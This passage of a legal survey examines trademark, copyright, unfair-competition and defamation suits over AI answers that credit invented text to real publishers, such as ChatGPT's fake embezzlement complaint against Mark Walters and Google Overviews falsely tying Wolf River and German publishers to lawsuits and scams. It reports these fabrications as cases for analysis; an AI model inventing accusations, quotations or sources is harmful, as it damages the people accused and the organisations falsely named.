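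The publishers' best reply is that Perplexity puts someone else's label on its own goods when it presents five paragraphs of its text under the *Post*'s name. As with false designation, this reply is weaker for a single sentence beginning "according to the *Post*". Grimmelmann's objection is therefore strongest for the most ordinary kind of misattribution.

Perplexity responded in a blog post that October, accusing media companies of wanting to own publicly reported facts. This reasonably answers a complaint about copying, but it doesn't address false attribution, because an invented paragraph contains no reported facts. In August 2025 the court rejected Perplexity's objections to being sued in New York, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025). That decision concerned where the case belongs and did not settle whether false attribution dilutes a trademark.

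The Times brought a separate suit against Perplexity in December 2025. Weintraub Tobin's *Trademark Infringement by Hallucination* (2026) describes the suit's false designation and tarnishment claims over hallucinations as largely untested. The suit could lead to a ruling on tarnishment, which the OpenAI litigation has not produced.

### Britannica's claim over missing text

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary subsidiary, Merriam-Webster, sued Perplexity in September 2025 and OpenAI on 13 March 2026. In the Perplexity suit, they object to logos, source panels and summaries that suggest they approve of inaccurate answers, according to Reed Smith's *Citation frustration*. They accuse OpenAI of false designation of origin and dilution.

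Britannica and Merriam-Webster's complaint against OpenAI covers omissions as well as invented text. Piracy Monitor's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster say OpenAI uses their content as clickbait* quotes their allegation that ChatGPT "misleadingly omits portions of Plaintiffs' content without disclosing those omissions" and reports their claim that it displays the result beside their trademarks. They say users will believe that Britannica or Merriam-Webster approved the incomplete version.

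An omission can misrepresent a source even when every remaining word is accurate. Suppose Merriam-Webster labels a word as offensive, and ChatGPT attributes the definition to Merriam-Webster but leaves out the label. Someone who then used the word in a job application could reasonably blame the dictionary. ChatGPT could likewise omit a warning from an encyclopedia's entry on a drug.

An older case, *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), supports this argument. The comedy group Monty Python objected when ABC cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute programme and broadcast the rest under the group's name. The federal appeal court that covers New York held that presenting a garbled version as the group's work could violate the Lanham Act. *Dastar* (2003) may have weakened that precedent, because both cases concerned credit for creative work.

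Britannica's theory needs a limit, however, because every summary leaves something out. If any undisclosed omission counted as false designation, attributing an accurate two-sentence summary of a long entry to Britannica would be unlawful. A workable rule could be limited to omissions that change the meaning and incomplete text that an assistant presents as the full entry. Telling users that an answer is a summary would solve the second problem but not the first.

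According to Fortune (2026), Britannica alleges that it approached OpenAI about a licence in November 2024 and that OpenAI turned it down. A licence would have settled the dispute over copying, but it would not have corrected false versions of Britannica's entries. Reed Smith similarly suggests that trademark claims may be harder to resolve than copyright claims.

OpenAI usually responds to publishers that its models learn from publicly available data and that this is fair use. Fair use in that sense is a defence to copyright infringement, so it does not answer Britannica's trademark claims. No court appears to have ruled on those claims in either suit.

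### ANI's claim over an invented interview

ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. According to NDTV's *ANI Sues ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Over Copyright, Fake Rahul Gandhi Attribution*, the agency alleged that ChatGPT had credited it with a "non-existent" interview with the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. A news agency depends heavily on other newsrooms' trust because those newsrooms republish its work, often without repeating the interviews.

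OpenAI said it had stopped using ANI's content, according to The Star's *OpenAI sued for unsanctioned content use in AI training* (2024). It also argued that Indian courts lacked jurisdiction because it had trained its models elsewhere and its servers were outside India.

On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI's request for a temporary injunction. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that he found ANI had not proved verbatim copying, because the articles it submitted were published after OpenAI trained the models. He also found no economic harm, since OpenAI and ANI work in different sectors.

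False attribution received little attention in this framework. Raw Law's *ANI Media sought to stop OpenAI from training ChatGPT* lists the main issues as jurisdiction, infringement through training, infringement through outputs, and fair dealing, an exception to copyright. The invented interview fits none of these well, because ChatGPT had no ANI interview to copy. The finding about different sectors is relevant to whether ChatGPT replaces ANI's service, but a fake interview can damage ANI's credibility with newspapers even if OpenAI does not compete for their business.

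ANI's evidence may also have been limited. SCC Online's *Khaitan & Co. represents OpenAI* describes the wrong attributions as "isolated instances", but it is a notice about OpenAI's own lawyers. The ruling was not final, and Chambers' *Delhi High Court's ANI v. OpenAI* reports that the main suit, which includes ANI's complaint of reputational harm, is still pending.

### Business reputation in Japan

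Nikkei and *The Asahi Shimbun* sued Perplexity in Tokyo on 26 August 2025, each seeking ¥2.2 billion (about $15 million). They allege that Perplexity copied their articles and damaged their credibility by attributing false information to those articles. Fortune (2025) reports that they base the false attribution claim on Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act.

That Act prohibits false statements that damage a competitor's business reputation. This prohibition seems to fit the newspapers' complaint more directly than dilution does, because it protects the business rather than its mark and doesn't require national fame. But Nikkei would have to persuade the court that when Perplexity credits the newspaper with a false statement about, say, a company's profits, it also makes a false statement about Nikkei. The parties must also be competitors. A newspaper can plausibly say it competes with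 a service that answers news questions, but the Red Cross would find this much harder to argue.

Perplexity disputes the claims, according to *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* lists the case as ongoing.

### Getty's watermark on AI-generated pictures

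The clearest court finding against an AI company in this group concerns Getty Images, which sells licences for photographs and puts watermarks on its previews. Some versions of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, reproduced distorted watermarks from Getty or its iStock brand on pictures that Getty had not made.

Stability argued that the watermark was a by-product of training and did not indicate where an image came from, as Appleyard Lees' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. The High Court in London still found some infringement in November 2025. It held Stability responsible, rather than the user who wrote the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*. Publishers could use this reasoning against a company that blames users for requesting a particular newspaper's article.

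Getty's victory was narrow. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the court found likely confusion only for iStock marks produced by the first versions of the model and Getty marks produced by version 2.1. The court found none for version 1.6 or the later SD XL, because nobody had shown that users in Britain had generated watermarked images with them. The stricter finding of an identical mark on identical goods appeared to depend on one real example, a picture of spaceships.

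Getty also relied on Britain's closest equivalent to dilution law, which protects marks with a reputation from damage and from others taking unfair advantage of them. Judge Joanna Smith rejected that claim for lack of evidence of harm. She later refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings, so Stability would have to ask the Court of Appeal for it directly, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*.

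A watermark labels the whole picture, so the ruling would help the BBC more against a fake report carrying its logo than against a single false sentence attributed to it.

### What each claim requires

| Claim | What the named source must show | Harm recognized | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal dilution | A famous mark and a commercial use likely to blur or tarnish it | Damage to the mark's distinctiveness or reputation | Four newspapers and Mashable passed the fame test at an early stage, and the newspapers later asked to drop the claim |
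| US false designation of origin | Likely confusion about who made or approved the content | Misuse of the source's name to mislead customers | Survived a motion to dismiss against Cohere, apparently undecided against Perplexity and OpenAI |
| Copyright in India | Copying of protected work | Unauthorized copying | ANI lost its request for a temporary injunction, and the suit continues |
| Unfair competition in Japan | False statements that damage a competitor's business reputation | Loss of business reputation | Nikkei and Asahi's suit continues |
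| UK trademark infringement | An identical mark on identical goods, or a similar one likely to confuse | Misleading signs of commercial origin | Getty won on some older model versions |

Japanese unfair competition law comes closest, in principle, to recognizing a newspaper's own injury when an assistant invents a report and attributes it to the paper. Dilution law also protects reputation, but its fame test excludes most organizations, and Grimmelmann's objection may exclude most false citations. False designation claims have a better record in court, though mainly for whole documents that carry a publisher's name. A university credited with a false statistic would struggle with all five claims unless the answer also used its name or logo like a label.

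## Defamation suits in the United States by Walters, Wolf River Electric, Starbuck and Keene

Defamation law protects reputation directly, whereas trademark law protects a publisher's name and copyright protects its articles. It might therefore better suit an organization that an AI answer falsely names as its source. Four American suits have tested defamation law against OpenAI and Google since 2023. In each case, an AI system attributed a false accusation to real organizations, but only the person or company accused of wrongdoing sued.

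### Walters and an invented court complaint

In May 2023, journalist Fred Riehl was reporting on a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. He gave ChatGPT a link to the foundation's complaint and asked for a summary. According to AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT replied that it could not open web pages. Riehl tried the same link twice more, and ChatGPT then summarized a lawsuit that did not exist.

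The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reprints the details from a court filing. ChatGPT wrote that Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder, was suing the radio host Mark Walters for embezzling its money as its treasurer. Walters had never been treasurer and had no part in the real case. When Riehl asked for the passage about Walters, ChatGPT produced a paragraph in convincing legal language, and then an entire fake complaint with the wrong case number. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the accusations were false, which Gottlieb confirmed, and he never published them.

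Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason let the case go ahead in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. She gave three grounds, each enough to end the case.

Cason first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's statement as fact, which defamation requires. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and he had seen repeated warnings about errors. ChatGPT had also told him that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the lawsuit began. An expert for OpenAI pointed to "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags" in the exchange, according to the ABA Journal. Cason added that Riehl had not actually believed the accusation.

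Cason also found that Walters had not proved fault. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation must usually show at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product known to make up statements about people. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

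As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. According to AEI, OpenAI argued that none of its staff knew of the output before Riehl saw it. OpenAI's expert also testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce errors, and Walters did not challenge that testimony.

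The last ground was damages. Walters admitted that the output had caused him no loss. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) and other accounts of the ruling explain.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, calls the suit "terrible" and draws only limited lessons from it. Goldman notes that if a general warning is enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in bringing more of these suits. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media law blog Inforrm, finds the result hard to dispute on its facts but expects warnings to count for less as people come to trust AI more. Riehl had unusually good reasons for doubt and, as a member of the foundation's board, could also ask its founder directly, while an ordinary user usually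 has only the general warning to go on.

ChatGPT named the foundation and Gottlieb as the source of the accusation. Riehl could have concluded that they had falsely accused Walters, whom Goldman describes as one of the foundation's media spokespeople. ChatGPT also portrayed the foundation as a charity that had let its treasurer steal for years, which might worry donors. But the only known reader was Riehl, a board member of the foundation who soon learned that there was no such lawsuit, so the foundation's claim would have been at least as weak as Walters's.

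### Wolf River Electric and a lawsuit nobody filed

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. On 2 September 2024 its staff found an AI Overview that began "According to recent news reports, Wolf River Electric is currently facing a lawsuit". It added that the state's attorney general was suing over deceptive sales practices, hidden fees and high-pressure tactics. The attorney general had never sued the company.

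Wolf River's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC, D/B/A Wolf River Electric vs. Google LLC* (2025), discusses each of the four pages the Overview cited: a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees, a customer review on Angie's List, an announcement by the attorney general and an article from KROC News. The last two concerned a real lawsuit from 2022 against other solar companies and lenders, and neither mentions Wolf River. Wolf River doesn't say that the *Star Tribune* article fails to mention it, only that the article doesn't report a lawsuit by the attorney general against the company, misleading claims about savings or faulty installations. This looks like entity conflation, in which Google's model merged customers' complaints about one solar company with a lawsuit against several others.

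Google's search box made the error easier to find by suggesting searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" to anyone who typed the company's name. The second suggestion led to an answer claiming that the attorney general had sued the company and won judgments returning over $300,000 to consumers.

Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to readers who believed what they read. PPC Land lists a customer who cancelled a $39,680 contract on 3 March 2025, another who cancelled a $150,000 contract two days later, and a nonprofit that withdrew $174,044 of work the following week. Some cancelled even after the company's lawyer told them the lawsuit was invented. Wolf River documented about $388,000 in cancelled contracts, but it says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 and wants more than $110 million in damages. It would have to persuade a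 court that the Overview also drove away customers who gave no reason, and that other causes, such as changes in demand for solar panels, do not account for the loss.

Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court in June. In November a federal judge was still deciding whether to return it to state court, and no ruling on the defamation claim appears to have followed by late 2026. Google said it had "acted quickly to fix" the error, but a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the claim that the attorney general was suing Wolf River.

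The attorney general's office was the main named source, and the error seems to have created extra work for it. Several of the AI answers advised readers to file a complaint with the office, and Wolf River says some customers did. The office could not sue for libel, because American constitutional law does not let government bodies bring such claims over their official conduct. The attorney general, Keith Ellison, could sue personally if an answer harmed his reputation, but few people would think less of a prosecutor for pursuing a dishonest seller. The *Star Tribune* has a more plausible grievance, because the Overview cited it for an accusation it had not printed.

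### Starbuck and invented news stories about sexual assault

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), describes a long series of false accusations, most of which Google's models supported with invented journalism. In December 2023 Google's chatbot Bard linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. When Starbuck asked for its sources, Bard listed two books and articles from *The New York Times*, the Daily Beast and the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group. He says none of these sources exist.

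In August 2025, Gemma, another Google model, generated a claim that women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, and attributed it to *Rolling Stone*, NBC News, the Daily Beast, Mediaite and the *Tennessee Holler*. The output also included claims that the journalist Yashar Ali had broken the story in *New York Magazine* and that the Los Angeles police had confirmed an investigation. When asked for more about the *Rolling Stone* article, Gemma described a scene in which Starbuck punched a woman and threw a lamp at her. It also generated a claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. For this it cited invented articles from CNN and the *Times*, as well as the congressional committee's report, which is real but does not mention him.

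Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, but Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) explains that a plaintiff in a Delaware court has to show only that success is possible at this stage, less than federal courts require.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who read the false statements. Starbuck alleged that two people had asked him about claims they got from a Google AI product, and that Google's AI had generated an admission that it spread falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. The figure is weak evidence because a model that fabricates magazine articles can just as easily fabricate a count of its users, and a chatbot doesn't normally have access to such records. Google made a similar objection, but Adams held that she could not assume the number was false before the parties had exchanged evidence.

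To show actual malice, Starbuck relied partly on another chatbot "admission", which was that Google had deliberately designed its AI to harm people its executives disliked. Adams called this theory "sensational" but would not rule it out yet. Starbuck's letters to Google's legal department are likely to matter more. Google received them on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over, which date from 14 August to 17 October. If the letters described the accusations and Google did nothing, a court could infer that someone there knew. Neither side has shown the court the letters' contents.

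Adams also noted that invented sources can be evidence of actual malice. That principle comes from cases about human writers, who know when they have made up a source. When Gemma makes one up, people at Google may not have known. Starbuck would still need to connect the invention to a person, because the law requires proof of what the people responsible for a publication knew, not what the company might have known.

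The ruling departs from *Walters* on whether a plaintiff must prove that a reader believed the accusation. Delaware law requires only that a reader would understand it as damaging. Adams also declined to consider Google's warnings until there was evidence of who had seen them. Bard's outputs are only background to the 22 later statements, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the case as being about Bard.

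The publications Gemma named have a stronger complaint than the *Star Tribune*. Gemma attributed to them detailed allegations of rape and violence against a living man, and printing those without evidence would be a serious professional failure. *Rolling Stone* would have particular reason to object because it retracted a 2014 story about a campus rape. None of the publications is a party to the case, and a victory for Starbuck would not repair the harm to them. If Google settled by blocking its models from discussing Starbuck, the models could still attribute invented stories about other people to *Rolling Stone*.

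### Keene and "according to Wikipedia"

James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. He alleges that an AI Overview in late May 2025 included the claim that he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". According to a later version, he was in prison for murdering three women. This was probably entity conflation too, because the series is about Keene's attempt to get a suspected serial killer in prison to confess. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement about him.

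Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) gives the fullest account of the case, though Bot Mutiny is a small site and some details appear only there. Google argued that its Overviews were starting points for research, not statements of fact. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports the same argument from a 12 January brief, evidently filed in this case, in which Google claimed that ordinary users would not believe an Overview that carried a disclaimer. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Chicago, let part of the suit proceed. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, who has to prove actual malice, and found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

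Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. It adds four statements from 2026, including one from June that again described him as serving a life sentence, and others that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says he complained to Google three times from May 2025 onward and received a private apology, but the errors continued for seventeen months. The amount he wants is unclear, because he gives a minimum of $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint but appears to ask for $250 million on a later page. Google had not replied by mid-October.

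Google named Wikipedia as the source of the false statement. This probably made the statement more believable to strangers, and it gave people who knew Keene's story a reason to blame Wikipedia. Many of them would have readily believed that Wikipedia was wrong, because anyone can edit it. That makes people more likely to blame Wikipedia for the error, but it also makes a lawsuit by Wikipedia harder, since one more supposed mistake would hardly change what readers think of the site.

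### What negligence and actual malice require of an AI company

Cason's ruling does not settle how careful an AI company has to be, because Walters offered no standard against which she could measure OpenAI. Wolf River can suggest one, since Google could have checked whether each cited page mentioned the company before displaying an accusation against it. A plain text search would have shown that two of the four pages did not. The *Star Tribune* article might have passed that search, so Google would also need to check whether the page supported the claim. Wolf River's case is the most likely of the four to produce a ruling on such precautions, because it is a private company and needs to prove only negligence.

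Courts may instead compare a company with the rest of its industry, as Cason partly did. Goldman warns that this favours the largest developers. OpenAI in effect sets the industry's standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not be able to afford to. The comparison would also do little to protect an organization falsely named as a source if no major developer checked the citations its models generate.

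For public figures, the main dispute is over notice. Once Google knows that a particular statement is false, repeating it looks reckless, but a model rarely repeats a statement exactly. Google's knowledge that Keene was not serving a life sentence doesn't show that it knew he had never sold guns. If courts require notice of each new falsehood, Keene's complaints will always come too late to cover the next one. If they accept any earlier notice, one letter from a public figure could expose Google to claims over everything its models later get wrong about that person. The sensible rule is probably to count notice of one false statement as notice of later statements with the same substance, but no court has adopted that rule in these cases.

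It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. At a newspaper, it would usually be the reporter's or the editor's. No employee reads an AI Overview before it appears, and the lawyer who opens a letter of complaint may have no power to change the model. Google made roughly this argument about Starbuck's letters. Adams did not decide whether the legal department is among the people responsible for what Google's AI publishes.

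These uncertainties may last for some time, because a company that expects to lose can settle before a court rules. Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, told *The New York Times* that she expected AI companies to settle any case in which they looked vulnerable. Meta settled a similar suit by Starbuck in August 2025, and he became an adviser to the company on its AI.

### Whether Section 230 protects AI answers

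Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Under this law, a person defamed in a Facebook post can sue the author but not Facebook. The law does not protect a service that helped create the content.

Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), by two lawyers at White & Case, describes courts as distinguishing between hosting other people's content and generating new content. On that view, an AI company's output is its own speech, and the company has no immunity under Section 230. But none of the four suits appears to have produced a ruling on this question. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case, and it accepted, for that motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory.

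An AI Overview is harder to classify than a chatbot answer generated without web sources, because Google builds it from other people's pages. If the *Star Tribune* had wrongly reported that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and the Overview had repeated this accurately, Google could argue that the newspaper had provided the information. Google can't argue this when none of the cited pages contains the accusation.

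This distinction helps organizations falsely named as sources, since they did not provide the material attributed to them. The exception is when a model copies someone else's error. For example, WebProNews published quotations that EFF's staff had never given. If an AI answer repeated one of them and cited WebProNews, the false attribution to EFF would have come from WebProNews, and Section 230 might well protect the AI company.

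### Volokh's argument and the free-speech objections

Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, has helped develop the case for liability. Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* quotes him as saying soon after Walters sued that such claims are "in principle legally viable" but that Walters's "should be hard to maintain". Both parts of this assessment have held up so far. He expanded on his view in the article "Large Libel Models", which The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog he founded, recommends to readers of the Walters case.

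Volokh argues that an AI company shouldn't escape liability by warning that its output might be untrue, because under an old rule a newspaper can't do so when it repeats a rumour. Walters's lawyers similarly compared OpenAI to a gossip who starts with "Now this may not be true, but…". Volokh also argues that a company should be liable if it learns that its model keeps producing a particular falsehood and does not act. For negligence, he suggests looking for precautions that the company could reasonably have taken, such as checking that a quotation exists before the model presents it as genuine. That check would protect a named source as much as the person described.

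The main objection to liability is that it would suppress useful speech. Cason wrote that under Walters's theory even a careful company could not operate a model like ChatGPT without being liable for every error. A cautious provider might refuse to discuss named people and businesses. A patient who asked whether a court had fined a clinic would then get no answer, even if the fine was real and a newspaper had reported it. American courts also worry that the cost of defending weak cases deters speakers. Google cited decisions in which courts urged judges to dismiss such cases early, but Adams found that Delaware had not adopted a stricter standard for them.

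Developers may also claim First Amendment protection for themselves. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects a platform's choices about how to arrange and present other people's speech. The White & Case lawyers regard the decision as an early guide to defending AI systems. The decision would help Google defend its choice of which articles an Overview cites, but it would help much less with an article that Gemma invented, because that article was not someone else's speech.

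The objection is strongest against a rule that punishes every mistake, and none of the plaintiffs needs a rule that broad. TLPC raised the opposite concern in an outside brief in a ChatGPT defamation case. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, the group argued that users may well believe what a chatbot tells them and have no real chance to negotiate the terms on which companies offer it. Requiring a model to check its quotations and citations would also take very little away from users. For example, a patient who is told that a clinic was fined loses nothing of value if the chatbot leaves out a false credit to the BBC.

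### Whether a newspaper could sue over an accusation it never published

The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* counts false attribution as a form of AI defamation, citing ANI's complaint about the invented Rahul Gandhi interview. None of the four American suits tests whether false attribution is defamatory. The *Star Tribune* would be a useful test case, since an AI Overview cited the newspaper for a lawsuit it had not reported.

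The newspaper's first difficulty as a plaintiff is that the statement does not sound like an insult. A reader who believes that the attorney general sued Wolf River may think less of the company, but will think the *Star Tribune* did its job. The statement harms the newspaper only among readers who know that the lawsuit is fictitious and still believe that the *Star Tribune* reported it.

| What the reader believes | Harm to Wolf River | Harm to the *Star Tribune* |
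|---|---|---|
| The lawsuit is real and the newspaper reported it | Yes | Little, unless the reader later learns the truth |
| The lawsuit is invented but the newspaper reported it | Little | Yes |
| The lawsuit is real but the newspaper did not report it | Yes | Little |
| The lawsuit is invented and the newspaper did not report it | Little | Little |

A customer's cancelled contract is good evidence of harm to Wolf River but not of harm to the *Star Tribune*. The newspaper's best witnesses might be Wolf River's own managers. If they had read the Overview and written to the *Star Tribune* to demand a correction, they would have known the accusation was false and blamed the newspaper for it.

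When a statement harms a plaintiff's reputation only among readers who know some further fact, many states require the plaintiff to prove a specific financial loss. New York courts also often require this proof when a statement accuses a professional of a single mistake, reasoning that everyone makes mistakes. Both rules could apply to a newspaper that an AI system wrongly credits with one false report. The newspaper would have a stronger case if the system had credited it with several false reports, or with something no competent editor would print, such as the story Gemma attributed to *Rolling Stone*.

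A source has a stronger defamation claim if it was falsely quoted. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations he said a journalist had made up. The Supreme Court recognized that a false quotation can damage a speaker's reputation by suggesting an attitude the speaker does not hold, even if the facts in it are true. This closely matches EFF's complaint about WebProNews. If a chatbot falsely quoted an anti-racism charity as endorsing a racist policy, for example, the quotation alone would be enough to make readers think badly of the charity.

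The source would also have to prove that the attribution was false. This should be easier for a newspaper with a complete archive than for the Red Cross, whose records are partly uncatalogued. The source would then have to prove fault. A national newspaper or a well-known charity may well count as a public figure and need to show actual malice, while a small local charity would probably need to show only negligence.

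Damages may be the hardest element for an organization to prove. Starbuck's case survived partly because he alleged emotional distress, which Tennessee law accepts as an injury. An organization cannot suffer emotional distress, so it would need evidence that it lost subscribers, donors or customers, or that people who saw the answer thought less of it. The BBC's finding that 42% of people would trust a source less after an AI error would not be enough, because it does not identify anyone who saw a particular answer. The cost of searching an archive and answering angry letters is easier to document, but it is usually much lower than the cost of a lawsuit, and a court might not treat it as harm to reputation.

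An organization that finds it has been falsely named as a source can improve its legal position by writing to the AI company immediately, quoting the answer and asking for a retraction. Walters lost any chance of punitive damages by not asking for one, while Starbuck's letters helped his case continue. The letter would have to describe the false attribution itself. If only Wolf River had complained, the company would know that the lawsuit was invented, but not necessarily that the *Star Tribune* never reported it.

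## Defamation rulings in Germany against Google and xAI

German courts have ordered two AI companies to stop repeating false claims about organizations. The Hamburg Regional Court issued an order against xAI in September 2025, and the Munich Regional Court I ruled against Google on 28 May 2026. Unlike Walters in the United States, the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the AI company was at fault. In both cases, the AI system attributed its claims to a source that took no part in the lawsuit.

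### How Google linked two publishers to a scam

The Munich judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns a publishing house with 12 imprints and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The parent company sells its imprints' titles through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

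On 20 January 2026 that search produced an AI Overview that began "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It linked the shop to "subscription traps", in which customers unknowingly sign up for paid subscriptions, and to two other businesses, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. It accused the publishers of ignoring letters, withholding digital content customers had paid for, and changing names to be harder to identify. It advised readers to reject unjustified bills and consult a lawyer.

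A search on 26 January produced a different Overview with similar accusations. It presented Medienverlag24 as another name for Verlagshaus24 and stated that customers received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many of them could not remember. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with either business. Google's model had apparently merged complaints about businesses with similar names.

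The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, also sending the letter by email, to demand that it stop and sign an undertaking with a penalty for any repetition. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. On 10 February the search still produced an Overview with similar main points. Google's next recorded response came on 24 February, when it asked for more information.

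Google later told the court that machine learning had changed the text. The newer Overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with a "dubious" business mentioned in similar contexts. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed the undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again.

Google also would not confirm that the January Overviews had appeared. The court accepted emails with copies attached and a printout of the full results page from February as sufficient evidence. Other organizations could easily collect the same kind of evidence if they see the answer before it changes.

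### Why the Overview counted as Google's own statement

The publishers relied on the corporate personality right, which German courts derive from the constitution. This right protects an organization's standing as a business or an employer. European data protection law did not protect the publishers because it covers only natural persons, and under the EU's AI Act they could only complain to a regulator.

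Under German law, a court can order someone to stop violating this right even if they were not at fault. A person who makes a false statement is directly liable, while someone who helps spread another person's statement is indirectly liable. A search engine that is indirectly liable usually has to act only after a complaint about an obvious violation. Google argued that it was at most indirectly liable because it merely displayed other people's information.

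The court disagreed. The Overview went beyond listing pages by answering the search with "Yes", arranging the accusations under its own headings and recommending what readers should do. Above all, it connected the publishers with the other businesses and claimed that they often changed their names. No linked page did either. The court held Google directly liable for the Overview because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

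It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to an accurate summary of a page that is itself wrong. Google traced some of the accusations to customer reviews, and the court replied that Google had adopted those claims by putting them in words no reviewer had used. Almost every AI summary rewords its sources, so a later court could read that part of the ruling very broadly. The finding about accusations that appear on no linked page is easier to defend, and it covers most of the false attributions that harm a named source.

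### Google's defences

Google relied mainly on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them, because people can't use the internet without search engines and a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can still find information through ordinary links without an Overview, and Google can compare an Overview with its source pages without contacting anyone.

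The other ruling, from 2013, concerned autocomplete, which suggests search terms. The Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible for its suggestions, but generally only once Google knew of a possible violation. The Munich court found that an Overview goes further because it answers a question that autocomplete only raises. Someone who sees "scam" suggested after a company's name may wonder whether the company is honest, but an Overview that begins with "Yes" tells them it is a scam.

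The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, also did not protect Google. It exempts a hosting service from liability for information that users supply if the service does not know the information is illegal, or removes it promptly on finding out. The court held that Google could not use this exemption because it had done more than host other people's content. The DSA also still allows national courts to order a company to end a violation, so even an exempt company may have to stop repeating a false claim, though it might not have to pay damages.

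Google then argued that users could check the Overview against its links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not excuse a false statement. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, because many people read a headline without turning to the article. The Overview likewise made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the linked pages.

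The court was also concerned that the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took some investigation to establish. Google had argued that the publishers' complaint did not reveal an obvious violation because Google could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other businesses.

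The court did not decide whether Google must check an Overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained twice. It suggested that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint. So although the order did not depend on fault, the judgment does not establish that Google is liable for every error as soon as it appears.

### What the court refused

The publishers won on most of the statements they challenged, including the claim that they were "known for" dubious practices. The court classified this claim as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. Google lost on this claim because the opinion rested on the false connection with the other businesses. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, reasoning that an algorithm had produced the opinion and that it did not express anyone's conviction.

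Google had to prove that factual claims were true if they could seriously damage the publishers' reputation. It submitted reviews from customers who complained of poor service and of subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The court held that anonymous reviews were not enough. Placing the burden of proof on Google helps small businesses, which might find it hard to prove, for example, that they answer customers' calls.

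Two requests failed, including one over a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not consider the claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers' sworn statement did not mention the agency.

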